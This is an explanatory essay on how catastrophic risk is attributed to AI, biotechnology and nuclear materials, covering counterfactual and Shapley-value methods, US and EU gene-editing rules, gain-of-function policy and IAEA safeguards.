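# Attributing catastrophic risk to AI or to another technology: comparisons with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology

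## What it means to attribute a risk to a technology

To attribute a risk to a technology is to estimate how much of the chance of some harm exists because of that technology, and how much would exist anyway. People have argued over such attributions for nuclear weapons, for genetic engineering and for nanotechnology (building materials and devices at the scale of molecules), and they now argue over them for artificial intelligence. The answer tends to settle which industry a government regulates and who has to show that a product is safe. It is hard to find for catastrophes in particular, because most of them would need several technologies at once. Most of the methods for finding it are older than the debate about AI. Epidemiologists worked out some of them to divide the blame for a cancer between tobacco and alcohol, and others come from the law of negligence and from game theory. (Security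 analysts also speak of "attribution" when they work out who carried out an attack, which is a different problem.)

Suppose a small group with little training in virology uses an AI model to plan its work and troubleshoot failed attempts to build a virus. It orders genetic material from a DNA synthesis company, builds the virus and deliberately releases it, causing a pandemic that kills a million people. The pandemic could be attributed to AI, to biotechnology, or to the ability to build a pathogen, which AI and biotechnology each supply in part and which a willing virologist could also have supplied. Someone who blames AI would want developers to test their models before release, while someone who blames biotechnology would want DNA companies to screen orders. Someone who blames the ability to build a pathogen would want controls on the hardest step, whether AI, biotechnology or a person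 provides the means to complete it.

Some of this disagreement goes away once the parts of the story have separate names. The hazard is the virus, since it does the damage directly. The enabling capability is the ability to design and build it. The human actors are the people who wanted a pandemic and worked to cause one. The social conditions are that no law required the DNA company to screen its orders and that vaccine factories were slow to start. Under this division, neither AI nor DNA synthesis is the hazard. But usage varies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses "hazard" for a dangerous capability of an AI model. That usage partly attributes the risk to AI before anyone has compared AI with anything else.

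### The tests

The but-for test is the simplest: would the harm have happened but for the technology? If the group would have failed without the AI model, the model was a cause of the pandemic. The answer is yes or no, and it concerns one event. A risk is a probability, so the matching quantity for a risk is a difference between two probabilities, the marginal risk:

marginal risk = P(C with T) − P(C without T)

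C is the catastrophe, T is the technology, and both probabilities cover the same period, such as a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits of this form for the most capable AI systems. One such limit might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to do a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They also describe a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following instructions from a system it deploys. They recommend that companies use these limits mainly to help set limits on what models can do, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable.

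Dividing the marginal risk by the total gives the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = [P(C with T) − P(C without T)] / P(C with T)

Epidemiologists use the same fraction for diseases. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) defines it as the average risk in a whole population minus the risk among people without the exposure, divided by the average risk in the whole population. People read it either as the share of cases that the exposure explains or as the share that would disappear if the exposure were removed, and Levine finds problems with both readings. The fraction also doesn't show how large the total risk is, so a technology can account for 90% of a risk that is too small to worry about.

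American courts have also used a looser standard. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that many judges follow, treats careless conduct as a legal cause of harm if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing the harm about. Judges and juries are to consider how many other factors contributed, how strongly they did so, and how much time passed. They also consider whether the defendant started a force that kept operating until the harm occurred, or only created a situation that was harmless until somebody else acted. An AI developer in the pandemic case would base its defence on the claim that it only created such a situation. The standard yields no number, and two juries could reach different conclusions from the same facts. The Institute dropped the phrase from its third *Restatement* and went back to the but-for test, with a separate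 rule for causes that would each have been enough alone. Legislators who write about AI catastrophes must also choose between these wordings.

Any test that compares the world with and without a technology needs a description of the world without it, and "without AI" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody ever invented AI, in which case biology, including defences, might be less advanced. It could mean that one group of would-be attackers cannot get access while everyone else can. Or it could mean that one developer never released its model, in which case the attackers would use a competitor's. Murray and colleagues use attackers who make little or no use of AI as their baseline. They estimate what AI adds to the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. AI companies disagree about whether to compare a new model with a world without AI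 or with the models that rivals already sell.

The choice of comparison matters because, without one contributor, others may cause the same harm. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives a stylised case in which ten people each replicate and publish GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. The full harm, which he sets at 10 million units, occurs as soon as one of them publishes the model. Removing any one of the ten would not reduce the harm, because the other nine would still go ahead. Each person's marginal harm is therefore zero, even though the ten together cause 10 million units of harm.

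### Two technologies and one pandemic

Some invented numbers make the arithmetic visible. Let the yearly probability of a deliberately caused pandemic depend on whether the world has capable AI and whether it has cheap DNA synthesis:

| | No cheap DNA synthesis | Cheap DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| AI | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The world has both technologies, so the risk is 1.0% a year. Without AI, it would be 0.3%, a reduction of 0.7 percentage points, so the attributable fraction of AI is 70%. Without synthesis, it would be 0.2%, a reduction of 0.8 points, so the attributable fraction of synthesis is 80%. The two fractions sum to 150%. The reductions sum to 1.5 points, although the two technologies together added only 0.9 points to the baseline risk of 0.1%.

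In a thousand such years, we would expect ten pandemics. On the simplest reading of the table, one would have happened with neither technology, one needs only AI, two need only synthesis, and six need both. Removing AI therefore prevents seven pandemics, and removing synthesis prevents eight. These add up to fifteen, six more than the nine that depend on either technology, because the six that need both are counted twice.

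The order in which the two technologies arrive can make the six joint cases look like the work of only one of them. If DNA synthesis came first, it raised the yearly risk by 0.2 points and AI later raised it by 0.7. If AI had come first, it would have added 0.1 points and synthesis 0.8. In either order, the joint cases seem to be due to the later technology. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes the same habit with a light switch. People think of the switch as the cause of the light because it acts last, and they forget the wiring and the bulb until the bulb burns out. Current arguments about engineered pandemics treat AI like the switch and DNA synthesis, which has been around for longer, like the wiring.

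### Why the fractions can exceed 100%

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published the standard explanation in 1976. He defined a cause as something that "initiates or permits, alone or in conjunction with other causes" a sequence of events that ends in the effect (quoted in Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2020, *Educational note*). In his model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the outcome, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Epidemiologists draw the set as a pie with the components as slices. If any slice is missing, the case does not occur. When a case has five component causes, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so it can be attributed in full to each of the five.

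Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. The rate is 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%), since the rate would be 3 without it, and alcohol accounts for 8 (67%). They conclude that the sum of such fractions over all the causes of a disease "has no upper limit". *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a similar example for lung cancer, with 35 cases per 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and smoke. Of these, 1 is a background case, 4 are due to asbestos alone, 9 to smoking alone and 21 to the two jointly. Ending the smoking would prevent 30 cases and ending the asbestos exposure would prevent 25. These add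 up to 55, more than the total of 35, because the 21 joint cases are counted twice.

The joint part is often large because the effects of different factors multiply. In the cancer example, smoking multiplies the rate by four and alcohol by three, so together they multiply it by twelve. An attack with several stages works the same way, since its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In the invented pandemic example, AI alone doubles the risk and synthesis alone triples it, so multiplying the two effects would give 0.6% for both. The figure of 1.0% also assumes that each makes the other more useful, for instance because AI helps people use the DNA they have bought.

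A common mistake is to subtract one cause's share of a risk from 100% and treat the remainder as the most that other causes can account for. In the 1970s scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it treats each case as having a single cause. Arguing that AI accounts for at most 20% of the risk of an engineered pandemic because biotechnology accounts for 80% makes the same mistake.

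A broad definition can also produce a high fraction. Levine points out that someone who counted being over 15 years old as a risk factor for breast cancer could report an attributable fraction of 100% without learning anything about the disease. Similarly, if "biotechnology" covers any method of manipulating organisms, every engineered pandemic involves it, and its fraction is 100% by definition. That figure doesn't help identify which laboratory method to worry about. Broadening "AI" to include every program that compares gene sequences could likewise raise its fraction but not lower it.

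The cause we attribute a risk to also depends on which factors vary in the data. In an example from Rothman and Greenland, certain fowl develop yellow shanks if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains and sees the trait in only one will call it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, will call it dietary, and both will have observed correctly. Similarly, the risk would vary with access to AI in a country where anyone can order DNA but few people have a capable AI model, and with access to DNA in a country where AI is everywhere but DNA sales are tightly controlled.

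### When either cause would have been enough

The count of six joint pandemics rested on a simple reading of the table, but other readings are possible. Pearce and Greenland warn that figures for a group do not reveal the pattern in individual cases. Suppose that of the ten pandemics, one needs neither technology, one needs only synthesis, seven need both, and one needs either AI or synthesis. The four probabilities in the table stay the same. But the last pandemic would still happen if either technology alone were missing, so under the but-for test neither is a cause of it. Redundant causes can therefore leave a harm attributed to neither technology, which is the opposite of the problem with joint causes, where the fractions added up to too much.

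Lawyers know the problem from cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a Minnesota case of 1920, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The railway could argue that the other fire would have burned it anyway. The court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, and the "substantial factor" standard owes much to cases like this. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) argues that some redundancy is always present and that it can make a true cause of disease look harmless. Levine reports a related result by Sander Greenland and James Robins, that the attributable fraction is usually well below the share of cases in which the exposure played a part. In the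 rearranged example, removing AI would prevent seven pandemics, but AI may have played a part in eight.

The usual legal repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It builds on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright developed and named it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). A condition is a cause of a harm if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the harm. This is close to Rothman's pie, and *Unraveling Causality*, a 2025 review of methods in epidemiology, notes that models like his exist in both law and philosophy. If the group in the pandemic story had one complete plan from an AI model and another from a virologist it had hired, and worked from both, the pandemic would still have happened without the AI's plan. But the set made up of the AI's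 plan, the DNA, the laboratory and the intention to kill was sufficient for the pandemic, and would not have been sufficient without that plan. So the AI's plan is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the virologist's.

In a variant of this case, the virologist's plan arrived by post and nobody opened the envelope. Intuitively, only the AI contributed. But under the but-for test the AI did not contribute, because without it the group would have opened the envelope and used the plan. A defender of NESS can reply that an unread plan was never part of a sufficient set of conditions. Critics object that this reply assumes we already know which plan was the cause, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

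*Causes and Explanations* (2005), by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, treats such cases more formally. It describes a situation by variables (did the AI help, did the plan arrive, did anyone open it) and by equations for how each depends on the others. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and if there is some way of holding other variables fixed under which changing the event changes the outcome. Further conditions restrict what may be held fixed and keep irrelevant events out of the cause. If we hold fixed that nobody opened the envelope and then remove the AI, there is no pandemic, so the AI was a cause. The unopened plan was not, because no permitted choice of what to hold fixed makes the outcome depend on it. Where the group worked from both plans, the 2005 definition counts the AI's plan as a cause, because it lets us suppose the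 virologist's plan absent, and the outcome then depends on the AI's plan. Halpern's 2015 revision allows variables to be held only at their actual values, so the two plans together are the cause and each is a part of it. These verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes, and two honest modellers may choose differently.

*Unraveling Causality* separates the question "what if?" from the question "why does it happen?" If four rivals sell equivalent models, the marginal risk from one developer's model may be close to zero, yet that model can still be an actual cause of a pandemic. The marginal risk is relevant to a regulator deciding next year's rules, and the actual cause to a court ruling after people have died.

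### Shares that add up

Sometimes people need shares that sum to the whole, for example to split the cost of a compensation fund between AI companies and DNA companies. They can use the Shapley value, introduced by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, which averages how much each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could be added. If AI comes first, it adds 0.1 points and synthesis adds 0.8. If synthesis comes first, it adds 0.2 and AI adds 0.7. The averages are 0.4 for AI and 0.5 for synthesis, which sum to the 0.9 points that the two technologies added. Each technology's share is the risk it adds alone plus half of the 0.6 points that arise only when both are present.

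Sempere recommends Shapley values over simple with-and-without comparisons for crediting people with what they achieve together. He lists properties that together single out the formula: the shares sum to the total, equivalent contributors get equal shares, the order of contributions makes no difference, and a contributor who never changes the outcome gets nothing. The method also assigns shares when contributors are redundant. Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual impact of zero on the invention of calculus, because the other would have invented it, but each gets a Shapley share of one half. Likewise, the ten people who replicate GPT-2 each get a tenth of the harm. A developer therefore cannot escape its share by arguing that a rival would have caused the harm anyway, which is an advantage when the purpose is to charge developers for harm.

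The shares depend heavily on who counts as a contributor, however. Sempere shows this with a charity that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state. Its share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government is a single contributor and about 45,000 if the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary. The pandemic example is just as sensitive:

| Contributors | AI | DNA synthesis | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
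| AI and synthesis | 0.40 | 0.50 | not counted |
| Five interchangeable AI developers, and synthesis | 0.20 (0.04 each) | 0.70 | not counted |
| AI, synthesis and the attackers | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Splitting AI into five companies halves its total share, because in most orders at least one developer is added before synthesis, and synthesis is then credited with the joint cases. In the last row, the attackers are necessary for every pandemic, so the contributors divide the full 1.0%. The danger is the same in every row. The method also needs a probability for every combination of contributors. Two technologies have four combinations, and ten have 1,024, nearly all of which nobody has ever observed.

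Even when the list of contributors is settled, a contributor's share doesn't reliably show how much a rule would reduce the risk. Suppose a measure would remove AI's contribution completely, and is worth adopting only if it reduces the risk by more than 0.6 points. With synthesis in place, the measure would reduce the risk by 0.7 points and so is worth adopting, although AI's share of 0.4 would suggest otherwise. If a government has already dealt with synthesis, AI's share is still 0.4, but the remaining risk is 0.2% and removing AI would reduce it by only 0.1 points.

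Commenters on Sempere's post made this point with one of his own examples. Two donors have $1,000 each. A joint project needs all $2,000 and yields 15 units of good, while separate projects cost $1,000 and yield 10 units each. Sempere observes that donors who each count the full 15 units as their own will choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. But if one donor has already paid into the joint project, the other can add 15 units by joining or 10 by funding a separate project, and a donor who goes by a Shapley share of 7.5 will choose the separate project, which adds less. Defenders of the method replied that this misapplies it. They argued that a commitment already made is part of the background, which leaves only one contributor, whose Shapley value equals the ordinary counterfactual value. Others added that large funders keep reacting to one another, so few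 of their decisions are really settled.

The defenders' answer seems right, but accepting it for technologies means accepting most of what the critics wanted. An AI regulator with no power over the DNA trade should take that trade as given and work with 0.7. If the regulators of both industries can negotiate with each other, they do not need shares to decide what to do, because they can compare the risk under each combination of measures and choose the best.

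They would still have to say what the measures are. Levine argues that an attributable fraction can be read as a preventable share only if one can name an intervention that would remove the excess risk and change nothing else. Her example is obesity, which changes in diet, gene therapy and liposuction could all reduce, with very different effects on deaths. Similarly, no available measure would simply remove AI. Ordering one company to block help with virology may do very little if four others keep answering the same questions. Ordering all five to block it could save much of the 0.7 points, but the benefit would be smaller to the extent that attackers could get the same help from a hired virologist or the block also stopped help with vaccines.

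## Genetic engineering: is the danger in the technique or in the product?

American officials decided in the 1980s that any danger from genetic engineering lies in the organism produced, whatever the method, whereas European Union law regulates organisms based first on the method used to make them. As a result, a company that changes one letter of a plant's DNA may need a full safety authorisation in the EU for a seed that it could sell in the US with little review.

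### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from more than one source. They cut out the pieces with enzymes, join them, and put the result into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the new DNA whenever it divides. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg had meant to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, but dropped the plan after other biologists objected. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a method simple enough for many laboratories to copy.

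Scientists feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying tumour-virus DNA might colonise people's intestines, or that bacteria might acquire toxins or antibiotic resistance they had never had. Nobody knew how likely this was. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone the experiments that the group found most worrying. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with a rule that experiments with a higher estimated risk needed stronger containment. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside one.

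The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the scale into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Putting DNA from most monkey tissue into *E. coli* required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because DNA from a close relative of humans seemed more likely to carry viruses that infect humans. Most plant DNA required much less containment.

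The guidelines thus attributed danger to both the technique and the product. The use of recombinant DNA brought an experiment under the rules, and the particular DNA and host determined how strict they were. The rules did not cover a laboratory that grew an unmodified and much more dangerous virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines as reassuring evidence came in. In experiments published in 1979, for instance, its scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, and the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. But an experiment still came under the guidelines because it used recombinant or synthetic DNA (and later RNA).

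NIH is now proposing to change that. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover any biohazard, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. Genetically modifying anything other than a plant would still bring research under the policy if the work poses a known or potential risk to human health. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft, modified plants would no longer be covered. The agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

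### The American answer

In the 1980s companies wanted to move engineered organisms from the laboratory into fields, and the US government had to decide whether such organisms needed a separate law. The White House science office decided that they did not. Its *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) divided oversight among agencies that already regulated products by their use. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate engineered drugs, and the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate engineered pesticides.

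The National Academy of Sciences made the scientific argument a year later, in *Introduction of Recombinant DNA-Engineered Organisms into the Environment*. It found "no evidence that unique hazards exist" in the technique or in moving genes between unrelated species, and concluded that the risks were the same in kind as those of unmodified organisms and organisms modified in other ways. Breeders had long altered genes crudely, since a cross shuffles thousands of genes at once and radiation causes random mutations. A plant does damage because it is poisonous or spreads like a weed, and it would do the same damage if a breeder had produced it by crossing.

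In *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989), the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, turned this into a procedure. An assessor should find out whether people have experience with the organism and the environment, whether they can confine the organism, and what it would probably do if it escaped. The Council added that knowing the process can help people understand the product, and that molecular methods often give the maker a better idea of what has changed.

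In terms of marginal risk, the American argument is a comparison between an engineered organism and the same organism produced by conventional breeding. If the two are identical, the technique adds no risk. The argument is convincing within its scope, but "the same in kind" refers only to types of harm. It doesn't address how many risky organisms people will make once they have the technique.

American practice also did not fully follow the principle of regulating the product rather than the technique. From 1987 the Department of Agriculture applied a special rule to engineered plants if the engineering involved a plant pest. The usual tool for inserting genes was a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, so the rule covered most engineered crops but not plants bred with radiation. In 2020 the department adopted a new rule that exempted many plants with changes that conventional breeding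 could have produced. A federal court struck down the new rule in December 2024, which restored the old one.

### The European answer

Directive 2001/18/EC, the main EU law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), defines them as organisms whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally". Random mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants, fits this definition, but the Directive exempts it because breeders have used it for decades without trouble.

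In Case C-528/16 (2018), brought by a French farmers' union and other groups, the Court of Justice had to decide whether the exemption also covered newer kinds of mutagenesis. These include gene editing, in which a molecular tool such as CRISPR changes DNA at a chosen place. The Court ruled that the exemption did not cover techniques developed mostly since 2001. It reasoned that their risks might prove similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that they could produce new varieties "at a rate and in quantities quite unlike" those of the older methods. The second reason would apply even if every edited plant were as safe as a conventional one.

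The European Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO rules did not suit many edited plants, and the law changed in 2026. The European Parliament voted for the new rules by 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. A category 1 plant has only changes of a type and number that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. An edit may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. A plant may have at most three such edits in each protein-coding stretch of DNA, and 20 for each copy of the genome. Developers may also insert DNA from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop. Once a national authority has verified that a plant meets these conditions, the GMO rules no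 longer apply to it. Other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need authorisation, while plants with genes from species that breeders could not have crossed with them stay under the old law.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the European Commission notes, edited plants remain subject to the existing GMO rules.

The EU's gene editing reform moves only partly away from regulating the process, though AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes it as such a move. Even when a category 1 plant has exactly the same DNA as a conventional one, it is subject to three rules that don't apply to the conventional plant: its developer has to apply for verification, its seeds must carry a label, and organic farmers may not grow it.

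### One mutation, two plants

Some herbicides kill plants by blocking an enzyme called AHAS. In rapeseed, changing one letter of a gene for this enzyme gives the plant some tolerance, so a farmer can spray the field and kill mainly the weeds. Breeders obtained tolerant rapeseed in the 1980s by treating cells with a chemical and keeping the survivors. Suppose a company now makes the same one-letter change with CRISPR and leaves no other trace in the plant.

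| Rules | Chemical mutagenesis | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No special review of the method | The same, if no plant-pest DNA remains |
| EU until 16 July 2028 | Exempt from GMO rules | GMO authorisation, tracing and labelling |
| EU from 17 July 2028 | Exempt from GMO rules | Category 2, so authorisation is still necessary |

In both places the company also needs approval for using the herbicide on the crop, however it made the plant.

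The edited rapeseed would easily meet the numerical limits for category 1, but the regulation excludes any plant whose developer intended the edits to make it tolerant to herbicides. (The only other excluded trait is the production of a known insecticide.) The stated reason is that careless use of such crops can breed resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, and the European Union acknowledges that this happens "regardless of the breeding technique". So the exclusion depends on the process, although the reason for it concerns the product. The chemically mutated rapeseed could breed the same weeds but needs no GMO authorisation.

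Supporters of the exclusion can reply that a law on gene editing was never going to control old varieties, and that it can at least avoid adding more. That is a fair defence of a political compromise, since Parliament had asked for the exclusion. But if the worry is resistant weeds, a general rule on herbicide tolerance would address more of the problem. Canada comes close to this by assessing plants with new traits regardless of how they were made. In 1995 its regulators reviewed herbicide-tolerant rapeseed that breeders had made by chemical mutagenesis.

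The European approach is also hard to enforce. The EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no test can distinguish a gene-edited plant from a natural or conventionally bred one with identical DNA. An inspector checking tolerant rapeseed would have to rely on the company's records to know which law applied. American inspectors have a milder version of this problem, since they too must know whether a plant is engineered before applying the plant-pest rule.

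### When the technique does matter

Detlef Weigel, of the Max Planck Institute for Biology, says in Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) that he sees no convincing scientific reason to treat an edited plant like a classic GMO if it has no foreign DNA and only changes that natural mutation could produce. In iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou*, Martin Pýcha, who heads a Czech farmers' union, finds it paradoxical that the EU restricted methods that change known genes in known ways, but not the use of chemicals and radiation, whose effects nobody can predict.

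Both points are strong against the claim that an edited plant is worse than its conventional counterpart, but weaker against critics who doubt that such a counterpart always exists. *New Possibilities on the Horizon* (2019), by the biologist Katharina Kawall, argues that editing can reach parts of the genome where ordinary mutations are rare or soon repaired, and can change many copies of a gene together. For example, Susana Sánchez-León and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had used CRISPR to make low-gluten wheat, altering 35 of the 45 genes for one group of gluten proteins in a single line. Random mutagenesis would be very unlikely to achieve this. A product-based assessor can still handle this case, because wheat with 35 altered gluten genes is an unfamiliar product, and unfamiliarity is one of the things the National Research Council wanted assessors to look for.

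The Court's point about rate and quantity is harder to dismiss. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) welcomes the new techniques and describes them as faster and more accessible as well as more precise. Suppose every new herbicide-tolerant variety has a 1% chance of causing a serious weed problem, whichever method breeders use. If they release two varieties a year by random mutagenesis and 20 a year once they have gene editing, the expected number of problems rises from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. The attributable fraction for gene editing is then 90%, even though no edited variety is riskier than a conventional one.

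A technique can also change who is able to act. Jan Plagge, president of the organic farming group IFOAM Organics Europe, has urged policymakers to pay more attention to who controls the technologies they deregulate. His group fears that patents on edited plants will concentrate control over the food supply. Examining a plant's DNA would not reveal that harm, because it comes from the legal rights attached to the method. But a change in patent law would address it more directly than a safety review.

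Defenders of product-based rules can answer the arithmetic by saying that an assessor would examine all 20 varieties. I think this mostly works for crops, because companies sell seeds openly and an assessor can examine them before farmers plant them widely. It works much less well for pathogens, because a pathogen can do harm as soon as it leaves the flask, and its maker may not intend to show it to anybody. If a technique allows a thousand more people to make one, waiting to inspect the product is a bad plan. But restricting recombinant DNA as a whole would also restrict the production of insulin and many vaccines.

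### Attribution to dangerous functions

American biosecurity policy found a way between the two by attributing the risk to what an experiment would enable an organism to do. Australian researchers had given it a push in 2001, when they added an immune-system gene to mousepox in the hope of making mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated. A National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink responded to this and other cases in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It recommended that experts review seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out, namely those that would:

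- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of species that a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

Nothing in the list depends on the method. This proved useful in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The group first introduced three mutations by genetic engineering. It then passed the virus from one ferret to the next so that more mutations accumulated, a technique biologists had already used in the 19th century. A rule about transmissibility covers both steps, but a rule about recombinant DNA would cover only the first.

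For years the government applied the functions only to certain organisms. Its 2012 policy covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins. A replacement, published in May 2024, had a longer list and a separate category for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and ordered a new policy. (Gain of function means giving an organism an ability that it lacked or strengthening one that it had.)

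The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and also names seven outcomes, most of them close to Fink's. It has no separate entry for weapons, but it covers making an agent easier to disseminate, as well as making a host population more susceptible and bringing back an extinct agent. It drops the list of organisms, so any biological agent can qualify. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which the policy defines as research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If an experiment only might lead to such an outcome, a single independent body must review it before an agency funds it. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts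 Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

Dropping the list closes an obvious gap, since a harmless microbe that becomes dangerous during an experiment would not have been on it. But somebody now has to predict the result of the experiment. A researcher can easily check whether a virus is on a list, but must use judgement to decide whether changing which animals it infects would have serious consequences for society, and two review boards could easily disagree. Experts who spoke to Infection Control Today fear that stopping carefully regulated work will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy partly addresses this concern by having reviewers weigh the benefit of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments. It binds only institutions that receive federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work everywhere would take legislation.

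The policy also distinguishes between designing an organism and making it. Anyone seeking funding to build an agent designed by a computer model must meet the same requirements as if a virologist had designed it. But purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. American rules for companies that sell DNA are also increasingly based on what a sequence does. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from 13 October these companies must catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Both rules apply when somebody tries to turn a design into a physical organism. Intervening at that stage makes sense if building the organism is the hard part, but works poorly if an attacker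 lacks only the design and can easily do the rest undetected.

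## Nuclear weapons: a danger tied to a scarce material

Nuclear risk is the easiest catastrophic risk to attribute, because every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to obtain. Without one of them, a state or terrorist group cannot build a weapon, whatever else it knows or owns. Even a hydrogen bomb needs them, because a smaller bomb made of these materials sets it off. The attributable fraction for the material is therefore 100%. Governments can count plutonium and enriched uranium and lock them up, which makes this figure useful, unlike the 100% that a broad definition of "biotechnology" gives for engineered pandemics.

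Knowledge is a much weaker barrier than the need for fissile material. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from published sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and an interest in nuclear weapons, but it never obtained the material. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead.

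Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share by separating atoms that differ only slightly in weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics*, calls enrichment the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and weapons makers normally separate it from the used fuel by reprocessing, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

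### What the inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. It measures this material in "significant quantities". It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount allows for unavoidable losses in processing.

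| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (for example, in 10 tonnes of natural uranium) |
| Thorium, which reactors can turn into uranium-233 | 20 tonnes |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models that draws on the nuclear precedent, describes how the inspectors work. They track all the nuclear material in a country, use seals, cameras and tamper-evident devices to back up the accounts, and carry out routine and special inspections. As in a warehouse stocktake, what came in minus what went out should equal what is there. A shortfall of 8 kg of plutonium could mean that someone is building a bomb.

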